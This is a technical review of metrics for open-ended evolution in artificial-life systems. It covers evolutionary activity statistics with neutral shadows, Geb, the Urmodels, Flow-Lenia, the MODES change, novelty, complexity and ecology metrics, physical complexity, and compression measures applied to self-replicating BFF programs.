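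The old method of setting the window compares two complete sets of readings, so it no longer works once the shadow resets repeatedly. Channon uses a symmetry argument instead. A component that makes no difference to survival is as likely to outlast its copy in the shadow as its copy is to outlast it, so its normalised activity should fluctuate around zero. The most negative value in a run shows roughly how far chance can move a component's activity from zero, and its absolute value becomes the threshold for adaptive significance. If a harmful component produced that value, the threshold is only stricter than necessary.

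A component counts as new only in the snapshot where it first reaches the threshold. Without this rule, a component whose activity hovered around the threshold could count as new indefinitely.

The symmetry also means that the luckiest useless component has about an even chance of passing a threshold set in this way, so it makes sense to add a margin. Channon used a threshold of 30 in every run, although the lowest value was typically about −10 and never reached −30. These values are apparently measured in snapshots, because activity can change only once per snapshot. A component therefore had to outlast its copies in the shadow by a net 30 snapshots, or about 30,000 time steps.

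### Geb passes again

Channon carried out 20 new runs with the repaired test. Five failed, three because the population effectively died out and two because it stagnated when the only remaining species stopped reproducing. In the typical run, which lasted more than eight million time steps, new activity stayed positive, and normalised total, mean and median activity all kept rising. The two sets of 20 runs took about three years of computing time on a single 1 GHz processor.

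Geb's genomes can grow without limit, but Channon argues that longer genomes alone could not produce this result. In a hypothetical version of Geb with random selection in both populations, genomes could still lengthen, but each component's normalised activity would fluctuate around zero, as it does for a useless component in the real test.

The repair deals with the drifting shadow more completely than with everlasting components. A single permanent component can no longer decide the result, but a majority still could. If slightly more than half of a system's components were permanent, and random selection kept removing them from the shadow, the median would rise forever. Constant turnover among the rest could supply new activity, so the system would pass even though most of it never changed. Many components in Geb's first set of runs did keep gaining activity for a very long time. Channon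 compares them to the genes that humans share with mice, flies and plants, which are old because so many species still need them.

### Nobody knows what the later agents were doing

Channon could explain almost no behaviour in Geb except that of the circling agents and the rebels, and most rebels already had networks too complicated to understand in detail. Graphs of how many agents were killing and mating suggested that a second species later took over in a typical run, but Channon could say only that its members shared some features with earlier agents and differed in others.

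This is a serious weakness for both uses of a measure. A scientist can't check whether the statistics correspond to anything interesting. An operator would learn that selection was preserving new components, but not what those components did or whether their effects were within the run's intended scope. Channon later listed building a system that passes the repaired test and also evolves behaviours people can see as one of the field's main challenges.

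### Attempts to pass with trivial systems

In *Validation of evolutionary activity metrics for long-term evolutionary dynamics*, Stout and Spector (2005) tried to build a system that would pass the test but that nobody would call lifelike. Such a system would show that the test means little. They used populations that changed only by drift, populations with a fixed fitness function, and populations whose fitness function changed at regular intervals. None reached the unbounded class.

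Channon reports that Stout and Spector credited much of this robustness to the component-by-component correction. They also noticed a trade-off between new activity and persistence when the fitness function is simple. A population with a fixed target keeps what works but eventually has nothing left to discover, while one with a moving target keeps discovering things but loses the old ones as they stop being useful. To pass, a system must keep requiring new adaptations while the old ones remain valuable, and Stout and Spector doubted that any simple fitness function could do this. Their failure to pass the test is reassuring, but it covers only the systems they tried.

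Maley had already claimed success with much simpler models, called Urmodels. They run on a grid of 256 by 256 positions, each with room for one species, and each species has a genotype of 32 bits. A run starts with one species and stops when half of the grid is full. Maley built four versions:

- In Urmodel 1, species spread into empty positions and mutate, with no selection. Diversity grows steadily, but the activity readings are the same as in the shadow.
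- In Urmodel 2, the species that differs most from its neighbours wins. Diversity and mean activity grow, while new activity appears to decline towards zero.
- In Urmodel 3, the species are parasites, and each does better the more of its bits match those of a fixed host. Diversity and mean activity grow, and new activity is positive.
- In Urmodel 4, the hosts evolve as well and do better the less they match. Diversity grows, new activity is positive and mean activity is bounded.

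Maley put Urmodels 3 and 4 in the unbounded class. Channon rejects both classifications because Urmodel 3 has less new activity than its shadow, Urmodel 4 has lower mean activity than its shadow, and Maley observed both models only during their initial growth.

Maley had anticipated much of this. New activity was rising in Urmodel 3 and falling in its shadow, so Maley expected the model to overtake the shadow eventually. Maley also argued that every world is finite and that life on Earth is probably still in its growth phase, so it should be compared with a model that is still growing. Channon's argument about Urmodel 3 is stronger. New activity that has not yet exceeded the shadow's is not evidence of adaptation, and a half-full grid reveals little about what happens when the space runs out.

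Urmodel 4 is a more difficult case. Its mean activity is low because each useful mutation soon provokes a response from the other side that makes it harmful. Selection shortens the lives of successful components, so a measure based on age counts them as failures. This matters to an operator because a new capability could spread through a population of agents and be replaced by a better one before either had accumulated much activity.

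### Pichler's ecosystem

One other artificial system is a serious candidate for the unbounded class. In *Natural Selection, Adaptive Evolution and Diversity in Computational Ecosystems*, Pichler (2009) built a world in which agents search for energy among obstacles. Their bodies and neural networks evolve, and they reproduce without mating. Pichler wanted behaviour that people could understand by watching, and identified four common strategies. Drifters are the simplest, foragers seek energy, avoiders steer around obstacles, and allrounders combine these abilities.

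The components were individual neurons and connections. Each received a unique label when it first appeared, and offspring inherited the label. Pichler averaged ten runs of 30 million time steps each. New activity was positive, diversity was bounded, and mean activity kept rising in the real runs but not in the shadow. This is the same pattern as in Geb's first pass.

Both of Channon's objections to that pass also apply here, because Pichler used an ordinary shadow and mean activity. Pichler thought that being in the unbounded class was probably necessary for open-ended evolution but not sufficient, and cited a report by Thomas Miconi that random selection can produce false positives. As a further check, Pichler used Miconi's measure of how the number of grandchildren an individual has correlates with the number its ancestors had. The correlation was consistently positive, so successful agents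 were passing on something that helped their descendants. This is good evidence of selection, but selection can continue in a system that has stopped producing anything new.

The thesis also contains a hint that visible novelty did run out. In another set of experiments, Pichler followed each lineage for 2,000 generations, about twice as long as populations usually took to stop showing new behaviours. At the average pace of those runs, 1,000 generations took about 45 million time steps. If the earlier runs went at a similar pace, the statistics that looked unbounded covered a period that ended before visible novelty ran out.

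By 2024, Channon could list only two self-contained artificial systems whose total activity was unbounded before any correction, Pichler's ecosystem and Geb. Only Geb had passed the repaired test. De Pinho and Sinapayen's predator-prey simulation did not pass it in 2026.

### Measuring spread instead of age

Urmodel 4 led Maley to suggest a different way of counting new adaptations. A component would count if it was young but already had many copies, because a useful mutation should spread faster than it would by chance. Non-neutral evolutionary activity, a measure that Droop and Hickinbotham published in 2012, also tracks spread. It has attracted new interest because it needs only a record of how common each component is.

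Let pᵢ(t) be component i's share of the population at time t. In the version that Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist*, use, the component adds

Δᵢ(t) = (pᵢ(t) − pᵢ(t−1))² if its share has risen, and 0 otherwise.

The activity of a run is the sum of these increments over all components and all times. A component whose share stays steady adds nothing, however long it lasts.

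Because the increase is squared, sudden rises count for much more than gradual ones. If a genotype goes from 10% to 30% of the population between two measurements, it adds 0.2², or 0.04. If it makes the same gain in ten equal steps, it adds ten times 0.02², or 0.004. The small fluctuations typical of drift in a large population therefore add only a little, but the formula doesn't estimate how much. In a small population, chance can also produce large jumps.

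The same arithmetic makes the result depend on how often the researcher measures. Someone who measured only at the beginning and end of that gradual rise would record 0.04 instead of 0.004. Michel and colleagues found in their simulations that longer intervals between measurements gave higher activity per step. Two runs are therefore comparable only if they were measured at the same intervals.

A rising total is also weak evidence of open-endedness. Suppose two genotypes take turns holding 60% of the population, while the other holds 40%. Each swap adds 0.04, so 100 swaps add 4, and the total keeps growing for as long as the swaps continue, even though nothing new appears.

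### Flow-Lenia

Researchers have used this measure in Flow-Lenia, a recent cellular automaton. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change according to the contents of neighboring cells. In Flow-Lenia the cells contain matter, which moves but does not appear or vanish in the basic model. The matter carries some of the parameters that determine how it moves, so blobs with different parameters can share a world, compete and convert one another's matter. Each distinct set of parameters counts as a component.

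*Flow-Lenia* (Plantec, Hamon and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations of 500,000 time steps, with five repetitions for each setting. Mutations altered the parameters in random patches of the grid. Activity grew roughly linearly over time and was lower when mutations were more frequent. Echo and Ecolab also lost adaptive activity when mutation rates were too high.

Plantec and colleagues then compared three versions of the world. The basic version kept the total amount of matter constant. A "dissipative" version regularly removed matter and added new creatures with random parameters. In a third version, creatures constantly lost matter and had to find food. They expected the last two to evolve more actively, because energy loss and scarce resources are important in theories of life's origins. At first the results matched this expectation, with the most activity in the dissipative world and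 the least in the basic one.

However, their formula multiplies each increment by the total amount of matter, which was not constant in the dissipative and food worlds. When Plantec and colleagues divided by this total, the order reversed. The dissipative world had by far the lowest activity, and the basic world had the highest on average, although the food world had nearly caught up by the end. They did not compare the worlds with a neutral shadow, so even the corrected figures do not show how much of the activity came from selection. A shadow like Echo's would be hard to build for Flow-Lenia, because it has no separate births and deaths to copy.

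To study how activity changes with world size and run length, Michel and colleagues took 40 varied worlds from an earlier search and ran each at six sizes and seven durations, for a total of 1,680 simulations. Total activity increased with both size and time, as expected of a running sum over a larger world, while activity per unit of matter and time generally decreased. Yet some of the largest worlds, with grids of 1,536 by 1,536 cells, produced coherent patterns bigger than the original 256 by 256 grid. The smaller worlds produced nothing comparable. Someone tracking only the corrected activity would have seen it decline in the same worlds where a new kind of structure was appearing.

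## The MODES toolbox: change, novelty, complexity and ecology

The MODES toolbox (Measurements of Open-ended Dynamics in Evolving Systems) replaces the activity test's single classification with four numbers, for change, novelty, complexity and ecology. Dolson and colleagues built it for researchers who want to know how a particular setting affects a system. Such researchers would learn more from finding that doubling the population raises novelty but leaves complexity unchanged than from finding that the system is still in the bounded class.

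The four measurements build on one another. Change comes first, because a population that stays the same cannot produce anything new. Novelty is stricter, since a population can change by returning to earlier forms. Complexity and diversity cannot keep growing unless novelty continues. Major transitions would come at the top, but the toolbox has no metric for them yet. Dolson and colleagues think a fully open-ended system needs all of these, and that even together they may not be enough.

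"The MODES Toolbox" also criticizes the neutral shadow on practical grounds. To build one, a researcher has to find every point where selection acts and replace it with a random choice, which is hard in many systems. Most simulations can record ancestry much more easily.

### From an ancestry record to four numbers

The calculation has four steps:

1. At some timepoint A, the program gives every organism its own lineage label. Offspring inherit the label.
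2. After t generations, where t is the filter length, the program checks which labels still exist. The organisms from timepoint A that started those lineages pass the persistence filter. The metrics describe these original organisms and ignore what their descendants have become.
3. The program disables each site in a persistent organism's genome, one at a time, and measures fitness again. If fitness falls, the site is informative. If fitness stays the same or rises, the program discards the site. The sequence of informative sites that remains is the component.
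4. The program compares the current set of components with earlier sets and computes the metrics.

The third step stops the program from counting two genomes as different when they differ only at sites that do nothing. How to disable a site depends on the system. In Avida, the number of instructions between two others can carry information, so the program has to replace an instruction with one that does nothing, rather than delete it. For systems that do not define fitness, Dolson and colleagues suggest using the average number of offspring over a lifetime.

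Let F be the set of components that pass the filter now, F′ the set that passed at the previous timepoint, and H the set of all components that have passed at any earlier timepoint. The metrics are:

- Change is the number of components in F that are not in F′.
- Novelty is the number of components in F that are not in H.
- Complexity is the largest number of informative sites in any component in F.
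- Ecology is the Shannon entropy of F, −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c), where p(c) is the share of F that component c occupies.

Suppose P and Q passed the filter last time, and Q, R and S pass now. R had also persisted long before and then disappeared. R and S were both absent from the previous set, so change is 2. The loss of P adds nothing. Only S has never passed before, so novelty is 1. If Q has a share of 0.5 while R and S have 0.25 each, then ecology is

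−(0.5 × log₂ 0.5 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.25 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.25) = 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 bits.

Three equal shares would give about 1.58 bits, and a single component would give 0. If Q, R and S have 12, 9 and 15 informative sites, complexity is 15.

If the next set contains only P and R, change is 1 and novelty is 0, because P is returning. A population that cycles among old forms shows continuing change without novelty. The two genotypes from the previous section that kept raising the measure of spread by swapping places would score zero on both change and novelty, because neither ever leaves the population.

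A component that appears and dies out before t generations have passed never enters the history. If it evolves again and persists, it counts as novel then, but only that once. Readings can be taken more often than every t generations, but each is delayed because it requires data from t generations after the timepoint being measured.

### How long a lineage has to last

A short filter removes only harmful mutants, which tend to disappear within a few generations. Channon's work on Geb already used such a filter, one snapshot long. Removing neutral mutants requires a much longer filter, because a neutral lineage can survive for a long time by luck.

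Coalescence theory, which describes how lineages merge when traced back in time, can help in choosing the filter's length. In an asexual population with nothing to preserve diversity, lineages die out until everyone alive descends from a single member of the original population. The time this takes is the coalescence time, and Dolson and colleagues give its median as 2N generations for a well-mixed population of N individuals without selection. Ideally, the filter would be longer than almost any coalescence time, so that it let through only the common ancestor of the whole later population. If several individuals still passed, something in the ecology would have to be keeping their lineages alive together.

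Such a filter may be impractical. Coalescence times have a long tail, so even 4,000 generations would be enough only half the time in a neutral population of 2,000. Selection shortens these times because fit lineages displace the others sooner. Dolson and colleagues found that much shorter filters worked in practice. They tried lengths of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 generations in Avida at each of three population sizes, and 4,000 in the largest population. A filter length equal to the population size seemed adequate. Shorter filters made the readings much more variable, and longer ones reduced the noise only a little.

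Two readings are comparable only if their filters match. Dolson and colleagues advise measuring t in generations and keeping t consistent relative to population size. Even then, stronger selection lets fewer lineages through, so a setting that changes the strength of selection also changes how strict the filter is.

### Remembering everything that has ever persisted

The novelty metric requires a permanent record of every component that has passed the filter, which uses more memory than anything else in the toolbox. Because the program only has to recognise repeats, Dolson and colleagues recommend a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that can do this without storing the components themselves.

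A Bloom filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To record a component, the program uses several functions to convert it into a few positions in the row and sets the bits there to 1. To check a component, it looks up the same positions. If any of the bits is 0, the component has never passed before. If they are all 1, it has probably passed, although other components may have set those bits. The program can therefore overlook a new component, but it never counts an old one as new. A longer row makes this mistake rarer. Dolson and colleagues accept the risk because it only makes the metric more conservative. An operator would want to keep the risk very small, since an overlooked component could be the important one.

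The ancestry record also has to stay manageable. The program can delete any lineage with no living members, and any ancestor that died more than t generations ago.

### Tests on NK landscapes

Dolson and colleagues first tried the metrics on NK landscapes, a standard way of generating random fitness functions. An organism is a string of N bits. Each bit's contribution to fitness depends on its own value and the values of the next K bits. A low K gives a smooth landscape with few peaks, while a high K gives one with many peaks because each mutation alters many contributions at once.

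The baseline had N = 20, K = 3 and a population of 200. Each bit had a 5% chance of mutating, or about one mutation per offspring. The eight variants were:

- a rugged landscape with K = 10;
- longer genomes with N = 100, and a mutation rate of 1% per bit to keep the rate per genome the same;
- a low mutation rate of 0.5%;
- a high mutation rate of 10%;
- a small population of 20;
- a large population of 1,000;
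- an environment that switched between two landscapes every 500 generations;
- fitness sharing, in which similar organisms lower one another's fitness.

The filter length always equalled the population size.

By the end of the baseline runs, change was close to zero and all but one replicate had stopped producing novelty. People expect this stagnation from a simple evolutionary algorithm. In the switching environment, change spiked after each switch but soon fell again.

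Dolson and colleagues measured each effect size as Glass's Δ, the difference between the variant's mean and the baseline's, divided by a standard deviation. As a rough guide, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. The high mutation rate and fitness sharing gave the most informative results.

| Metric | High mutation rate | Fitness sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Change | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Novelty | 0.30 | No significant effect |
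| Complexity | −2.6 | No effect size given |
| Ecology | No significant increase | 0.91 |

Fitness sharing kept the population changing and diverse without raising novelty. Dolson and colleagues presume that the population was cycling among genotypes it had already found. An overall activity score could have hidden this. They also say that fitness sharing increases diversity but reduces complexity, although in their complexity results they report a reduction only with the high mutation rate and the small population.

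The high-mutation variant was the only one that still reliably produced novelty at the end. It also sharply reduced complexity, because frequent mutation makes it hard for a population to stay on a fitness peak. The small-population variant showed a milder version of the same pattern, with effects of 0.33 on change and −0.23 on complexity.

The complexity metric is crude on these landscapes. At any peak, low or high, changing any single bit lowers fitness, so all 20 sites count as informative. A score of 20 therefore means only that some organism has reached a peak. Most variants reached this maximum fairly reliably, after which the metric could not rise any further.

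### Tests in Avida

Dolson and colleagues used Avida for a more realistic test of the metrics. In the "empty" environment, programs gain an advantage only by copying themselves more efficiently. The "Logic 9" environment also rewards them for computing logic functions of one or two inputs. The researchers ran each environment with populations of 500, 1,000 and 2,000, with 30 runs per combination.

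Novelty declined gradually in Avida, presumably because beneficial mutations became harder to find, though the decline was slower than on the NK landscapes. The graphs of novelty and change looked almost identical, so hardly any old genotypes were returning. This fits earlier findings that fitness in Avida keeps rising.

The two environments differed most clearly in complexity. In the empty one, complexity rose quickly, then fell and levelled off as selection favoured shorter ways of doing the same job. Evolution continued there despite the fall, since change never quite reached zero. In Logic 9, complexity was still rising at the end, because programs need complex code to make good use of the tasks.

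Population size made little difference to change in the empty environment. In Logic 9, larger populations had slightly more change, especially early on, and change was higher overall than in the empty environment. Each environment has only one niche, so a filter long enough to guarantee coalescence would have kept change at 1 or below in both. The shorter filter let several lineages through when they kept pace with one another for a long time, which happened more often in Logic 9. Dolson and colleagues call this an unexpected benefit. The difference between the environments is real, but its size depends on how many of these lineages the filter lets through.

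These tests show that the metrics respond sensibly in two systems whose behaviour was already familiar, but they are weaker evidence of how the metrics would perform in an unfamiliar system. Dolson and colleagues leave a direct comparison between the persistence filter and a shadow run to future work. That comparison would have shown how much of the novelty at the high mutation rate was due to chance.

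### Persistence without adaptation

Channon objects that the filter cannot adequately replace the shadow, because it tests only for persistence and so cannot exclude components that persist without being useful. Channon still finds the idea promising, and would accept a future filter that removed non-adaptive persistence without a shadow.

Dolson and colleagues had already conceded that their filter lets some drift through. They see this mainly as an advantage, because drift can be important in evolution. For example, a population may have to drift through a neutral or slightly harmful form before it can reach a better one. They acknowledge that researchers may sometimes want to remove drift, in which case the metrics also work with a shadow run.

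Lengthening the filter cannot fully answer Channon's objection, because every organism alive at the end of the filtering period descends from one alive at the start. At least one organism therefore always passes the filter, even with no selection at all. If mutation keeps altering whole genomes, a purely random population could keep registering change and novelty indefinitely.

Reducing genomes to their informative sites removes much of this problem. When no mutation affects fitness, no site is informative, so every genome reduces to the same empty sequence and change is zero. But two genomes can differ at informative sites and still be almost equally fit, so one can replace the other by chance. Frequent mutation can also let slightly less fit genomes pass the filter. Dolson and colleagues attribute the NK result to drift, which preserved new lineages for longer than t at the high mutation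 rate. The one NK variant that reliably sustained novelty therefore did so partly by chance, and its complexity collapsed.

The predator-prey simulation that de Pinho and Sinapayen tested suggests that raw persistence can be misleading. After they subtracted the shadow, total and median activity were bounded and fell below zero in every run, including the eight that had passed the easier test, and new activity was mostly zero. They did not use the MODES filter, but their result shows that correcting for chance can completely remove a persistent rise.

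Channon is right when the question is whether a system keeps adapting, and a MODES novelty reading then needs support from a shadow or other evidence of selection. An operator has less reason to mind if MODES also counts behaviours that spread by luck, because these can do as much damage as behaviours that selection favours. Counting them does, however, produce more alarms about unimportant variants.

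### Distinctions that the metrics cannot make

The toolbox measures change instead of accumulated activity, so it cannot distinguish some of the old classes. Dolson and colleagues say the metrics cannot distinguish a system that has never adapted from an uncreative one, which adapted and then stopped. The metrics also cannot distinguish a bounded system from one that, like Geb, is unbounded only because activity per component keeps growing. Classifying change as bounded or unbounded is not useful, so MODES could distinguish Geb from a bounded system only if Geb's complexity also kept growing.

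The change metric helps expose systems that could still pass the repaired activity test even though most of their components last forever. Dolson and colleagues point out that when selection is pushing every component in some direction, change should be comparable to the number of components. If 60 out of 100 components never change, change cannot exceed 40, however old those 60 become.

Trivial systems can still score well on the MODES metrics. In Channon's example of ever-longer bit strings, each new record length is a new component, so change and novelty continue. Deleting any bit makes the string shorter and less fit, so every bit is informative and complexity rises forever. Only the ecology metric might stay low. Using four metrics reduces the risk of being misled by a single trend, but researchers still have to examine what has evolved.

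### What single knockouts miss

Disabling one site at a time works well if each site contributes to fitness independently, but often sites interact. Suppose a program contains two copies of a ten-instruction routine and needs only one. Disabling an instruction in either copy doesn't affect fitness, because the other copy still works, so the routine adds nothing to the count. In a program with a single copy, the same routine would add 10. Dolson and colleagues warn that fragile genomes may therefore look more complex than robust ones. Interactions can also make two genomes that work in the same way count as different components.

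Testing sites in pairs would catch the duplicated routine. A genome of 100 sites has 4,950 pairs, which is often few enough to test, but about 10³⁰ combinations of sites, which is too many. Trying every possible instruction at each site and calculating how much the choice matters is more accurate. *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, an earlier study in Avida, took a similar approach and tracked complexity through the entropy of each site.

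Small effects are also hard to detect in systems where the only way to measure fitness is to let two strains compete, because the results are noisy. *Methods to Estimate Cryptic Sequence Complexity* (Moreno, 2024) calls sites "cryptic" if their effects are too small to detect individually or if they have a backup elsewhere in the genome. It proposes three knockout procedures for estimating the number of cryptic sites. The estimates matched the true numbers well in a simple model where Moreno had set each site's effect in advance, but that model is much simpler than a system with complicated interactions between organisms.

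### Does the toolbox work outside Avida?

López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, write that MODES applies only to specific systems and that some of its metrics "only make sense in AVIDA". Later in the paper, they describe the toolbox as offering portable algorithms.

The charge is wrong if taken literally, because all four metrics gave sensible results on NK landscapes, which have no self-copying programs. Change, novelty and ecology need only a way to identify components and trace their descent. The criticism is most likely aimed at complexity, which requires a genome made of separate elements and a way to measure what each one contributes. But researchers were counting contributing genome sites in systems other than Avida long before MODES. *Some Techniques for the Measurement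 of Complexity in Tierra* analyzes 103 distinct phenotypes from a 24-hour run and counts, for each one, the sites where every possible mutation changed what the program did. This count does not require measuring fitness.

Researchers have also adapted the metrics to other systems. Before the toolbox was published in full, Soros used a preliminary version in Chromaria, a world of coloured circles that must find a place matching their own colour before they can reproduce. Settled circles alter the colours around them, and so change the conditions for later ones. Soros treated circles with similar colour patterns as a species and followed the appearance of new species to assess change and novelty. The aim was to test three conditions that might be necessary for open-ended evolution:

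- individuals must meet some minimum requirement before they reproduce;
- new kinds of individuals must create new ways to meet it;
- individuals must decide for themselves how to interact with the world.

Soros removed the three conditions in control experiments and found strong evidence that change and novelty in Chromaria depend on all of them. Dolson and colleagues intended the toolbox for this kind of experiment.

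*MODES Analysis of Prediction Games* (Willkens and Pollack, 2023) used the MODES toolbox to re-examine the Linguistic Prediction Game, which researchers had thought might be open-ended. The results supported earlier hypotheses that the game reaches evolutionarily stable states. However, Willkens and Pollack found the dynamics subtle and thought that understanding them properly might require more sophisticated tools.

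A better criticism, close to the one López-Díaz and colleagues make, is that the toolbox's ideas apply to many systems but its measurements can't be compared between them. In Chromaria, Soros measured complexity by counting the elements of the networks that control the circles, without testing whether each element was useful. A complexity of 15 there therefore means something different from 15 in Avida, although comparison between systems was one of the toolbox's main aims. The toolbox also can't be applied to some systems at all. López-Díaz and colleagues study networks of switches that change state without reproducing, so there is no ancestry to record. Flow-Lenia, which has no separate births and deaths, would pose a similar problem.

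Dolson and colleagues argue that the metrics should also be relevant to living populations, and use the long-running *E. coli* experiment as their example. The bacteria's fitness keeps rising, new variants keep appearing, and some populations contain types that live on each other's waste. Dolson and colleagues match these findings to change, novelty and ecology, but don't calculate the metrics. Complexity is the hardest of the four to measure in bacteria, and they hope genome sequencing will make it possible.

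### Ten body forms in DISHTINY

The most detailed later study is *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Ofria, 2024), which uses DISHTINY, a simulation in which digital cells collect resources and can form multicellular groups. The researchers evolved 40 populations in 101 three-hour sessions. They chose one population with an unusual asymmetrical shape and, after every session, examined the most common genome within the lineage they were following.

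They measured complexity in two stages. First, they replaced instructions with do-nothing ones and kept each replacement that had no visible effect on the cells' resources. Then they disabled each remaining instruction in the original genome, one at a time, and let the altered strain compete with the original for ten minutes. An instruction counted toward complexity if the outcome clearly differed from those of 20 contests between identical strains. This measure closely resembles the MODES complexity metric, except that it describes one common genome rather than the most complex persistent one.

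The first stage was unreliable. In later competitions, 21 of the supposedly equivalent variants were significantly less fit than the originals. Moreno and colleagues suspect that the initial check was too short, or its world too small, to reveal what some instructions did.

The number of instructions that mattered for fitness peaked at 48 around session 39, then levelled off and declined. At least part of the decline may be an artefact, because later genomes ran more slowly. Each ten-minute contest therefore covered fewer steps and was less likely to detect a small effect. Using genome length as a proxy for complexity would have shown a very different trend, since the whole genome grew from 100 instructions to about 800 by session 40, and later to around 1,500.

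Moreno and colleagues identified ten distinct body forms and found only a loose connection between novelty, complexity and adaptation. One new form appeared as the count jumped from 25 to 43, while another was significantly less fit than the population before it. A third form appeared as complexity fell from more than 30 sites to fewer than 10. When that form appeared again in session 77, possibly after evolving a second time, it outcompeted the preceding population in every setting they tested.

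## Measuring complexity

Counting informative sites is one way to measure complexity, and the alternatives differ mainly in how they treat randomness. A long string of coin flips is as complex as a string of that length can be by one standard, because nobody can describe it more briefly than by writing it out, but it has no complexity by another, because it carries no information about anything. The choice of measure matters for evolving systems because mutation constantly adds randomness, and a measure that counts randomness as complexity can rise when selection stops working.

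A population with only four sites per genome, each either 0 or 1, is enough to show the difference. A site's entropy is 0 bits if every genome has the same value there and 1 bit if the two values are equally common. Physical complexity, which Christoph Adami developed with several colleagues, is the genome's length minus the summed entropy of its sites:

C = ℓ − (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_ℓ).

| Population | Site entropies | Physical complexity | Ideal compressed size per genome |
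|---|---|---|---|
| Every genome is 1000 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 bits | About 0 bits |
| Every genome starts with 10 and the rest is random | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Every site is random | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 bits | 4 bits |

The two measures run in opposite directions. The wholly random population has no physical complexity, yet its compressed size is at the maximum.

### Physical complexity

Adami and Cerf, in *Physical Complexity of Symbolic Sequences*, start from the intuition that a random string should have zero complexity. They measure how much of a genome is information about the environment in which it has to survive. This requires a sample of aligned genomes from an adapted population, because useful and useless symbols look alike in a single genome. Across the population, selection removes changes at the sites that matter, while mutation scrambles the rest. The resulting complexity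 is roughly the number of sites that selection keeps unchanged.

Adami and Cerf tried the method on 32 sequences of transfer RNA from one species of bacterium. Transfer RNA is a molecule of 76 nucleotides that cells use to translate genes into proteins. Many of the nucleotides form pairs, and a change in one goes with a change in its partner, so adding both entropies would count the same randomness twice. Adami and Cerf therefore counted the entropy of each pair once. They also excluded the three nucleotides that recognise the genetic code, which left 73. Subtracting the total entropy of 29 gave a complexity of 44 nucleotides.

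The formula underestimates complexity whenever sites are linked. If the last two sites in the middle row of the table always matched, the population would contain only 1 bit of randomness, and its true complexity would be 3 bits, not the 2 that the formula gives. Measuring how common each whole genome is would solve this, but it requires a population about as large as the number of possible genomes. For an Avida program of 100 instructions, drawn from an alphabet of 28, that number is 28¹⁰⁰.

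The Avida study, *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, got around this by testing mutants. The researchers took the dominant program from a population of 3,600, changed up to eight instructions at a time, and counted the mutants that worked at least as well as the original. Of the billion mutants they tried with eight changes, 34 did. Extrapolating from these counts, they estimated a complexity of 49.4 instructions before a major adaptation and 55.0 about 200 generations later, a gain of roughly six. But the estimated gain fell to three when they excluded beneficial mutants and counted only neutral ones.

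Estimates of physical complexity are too high just after one genotype takes over (top row of the table), because every site then looks fixed, including useless ones carried along with the successful mutation. In Avida, the estimate overshot after each adaptive event, then fell as mutation scrambled the useless sites again. It was also too high at the start, because each run began with copies of a single program. The overshoot may not matter for detecting takeovers, but measuring how much has evolved requires waiting for it to pass.

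Physical complexity depends on the environment. The bacterium *Mycoplasma mycoides* has a complexity of nearly a million base pairs in nasal passages and close to zero almost everywhere else, because it can't survive there. The researchers argue that in a large asexual population in a fixed environment, where each genome's fitness depends only on its own sequence, physical complexity can only rise. When the environment changes, it can drop as genes that are no longer useful decay.

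*How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) finds the original idea intriguing but is more critical of the calculation. Adami and Cerf assume that the average algorithmic complexity of a collection of strings roughly equals the collection's entropy. They acknowledge that this holds only for very long strings and nearly optimal coding, and real genomes meet neither condition.

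### Compressed size

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. No algorithm can calculate it for every string, so researchers usually run a file compressor and use the size of the output. This takes little compute and works on almost anything, from one genome to a snapshot of an entire world. It needs no record of ancestry or measure of fitness, so Michel and colleagues could include a compression ratio among their metrics for Flow-Lenia.

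Random data get the highest possible score, as in the bottom row of the table. A compressor can also miss patterns it was not built to find. An ordinary compressor treats the digits of π as random, although a short program can generate them.

Even exact Kolmogorov complexity would be a poor test of open-endedness. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* points out that a program that lists every possible string in order would pass, though nobody would call it creative. It passes because it keeps reaching strings more complex than any it has printed before.

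### Self-replicating programs in random code

Compression is more useful when researchers compare it with a simpler statistic. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made this comparison in *Computational Life* (2024), a study of how self-replicating programs can arise without an ancestor. They filled a "soup" with random 64-byte strings and treated each string as a program in BFF, a small language in which running code can overwrite itself and its neighbour. The system repeatedly picks two strings, joins them, runs the result as a single program and splits it again, with no rule that rewards copying.

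High-order entropy is the Shannon entropy of the individual bytes minus the compressed size in bits per byte. The difference is near zero in a soup of random bytes, where both quantities are about 8 bits, and zero if every byte is the same. It is large only when the soup contains a variety of bytes in repeating arrangements, as it does once copies of one program have filled it.

In 40% of 1,000 runs, high-order entropy jumped within 16,000 epochs, or rounds of interaction, as self-replicators took over. The jump occurred in only 3 of 1,000 short runs, which suggests that the initial random code seldom contained a replicator ready to spread. No replicators emerged in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, although it is possible to write one by hand.

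*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same Google team, separates two events that the compression measure did not distinguish. It introduces a detector for individual self-replicators. The detector places a program next to random bytes and runs the pair, then moves the contents of the second half to the first half and supplies fresh random bytes. After five rounds on each of several tapes, it counts how many bytes have survived in the same positions. A score of at least 48 out of 64 counts as self-replication.

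With this detector, Knierim and colleagues found that the first replicator appeared after an average of 2.5 million interactions, and that some replicators died out before they could spread. Compression had registered replicators only when they took over the soup. This difference between the two measures was clearest when the researchers cancelled interactions that combined too many previously copied fragments. Replicators still appeared in these runs but did not take over, so a compression measure would have missed them.

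They also found that the interactions gave replicators a way to spread but were not an especially good way to search for them. BFF tested about 5 million programs before it found a replicator. Drawing bytes uniformly at random took 29 million, but choosing instructions half of the time cut this to 450,000, and one further adjustment cut it to 94,000.

The direct detector also has weaknesses. One program, made mostly of two alternating bytes, kept 56 bytes in place even though its copying routine would eventually destroy itself. More importantly, Knierim and colleagues could build the detector only because they already knew which ability to look for. Compression can reveal a takeover by something unexpected, but only late, and it gives little idea of what has taken over.

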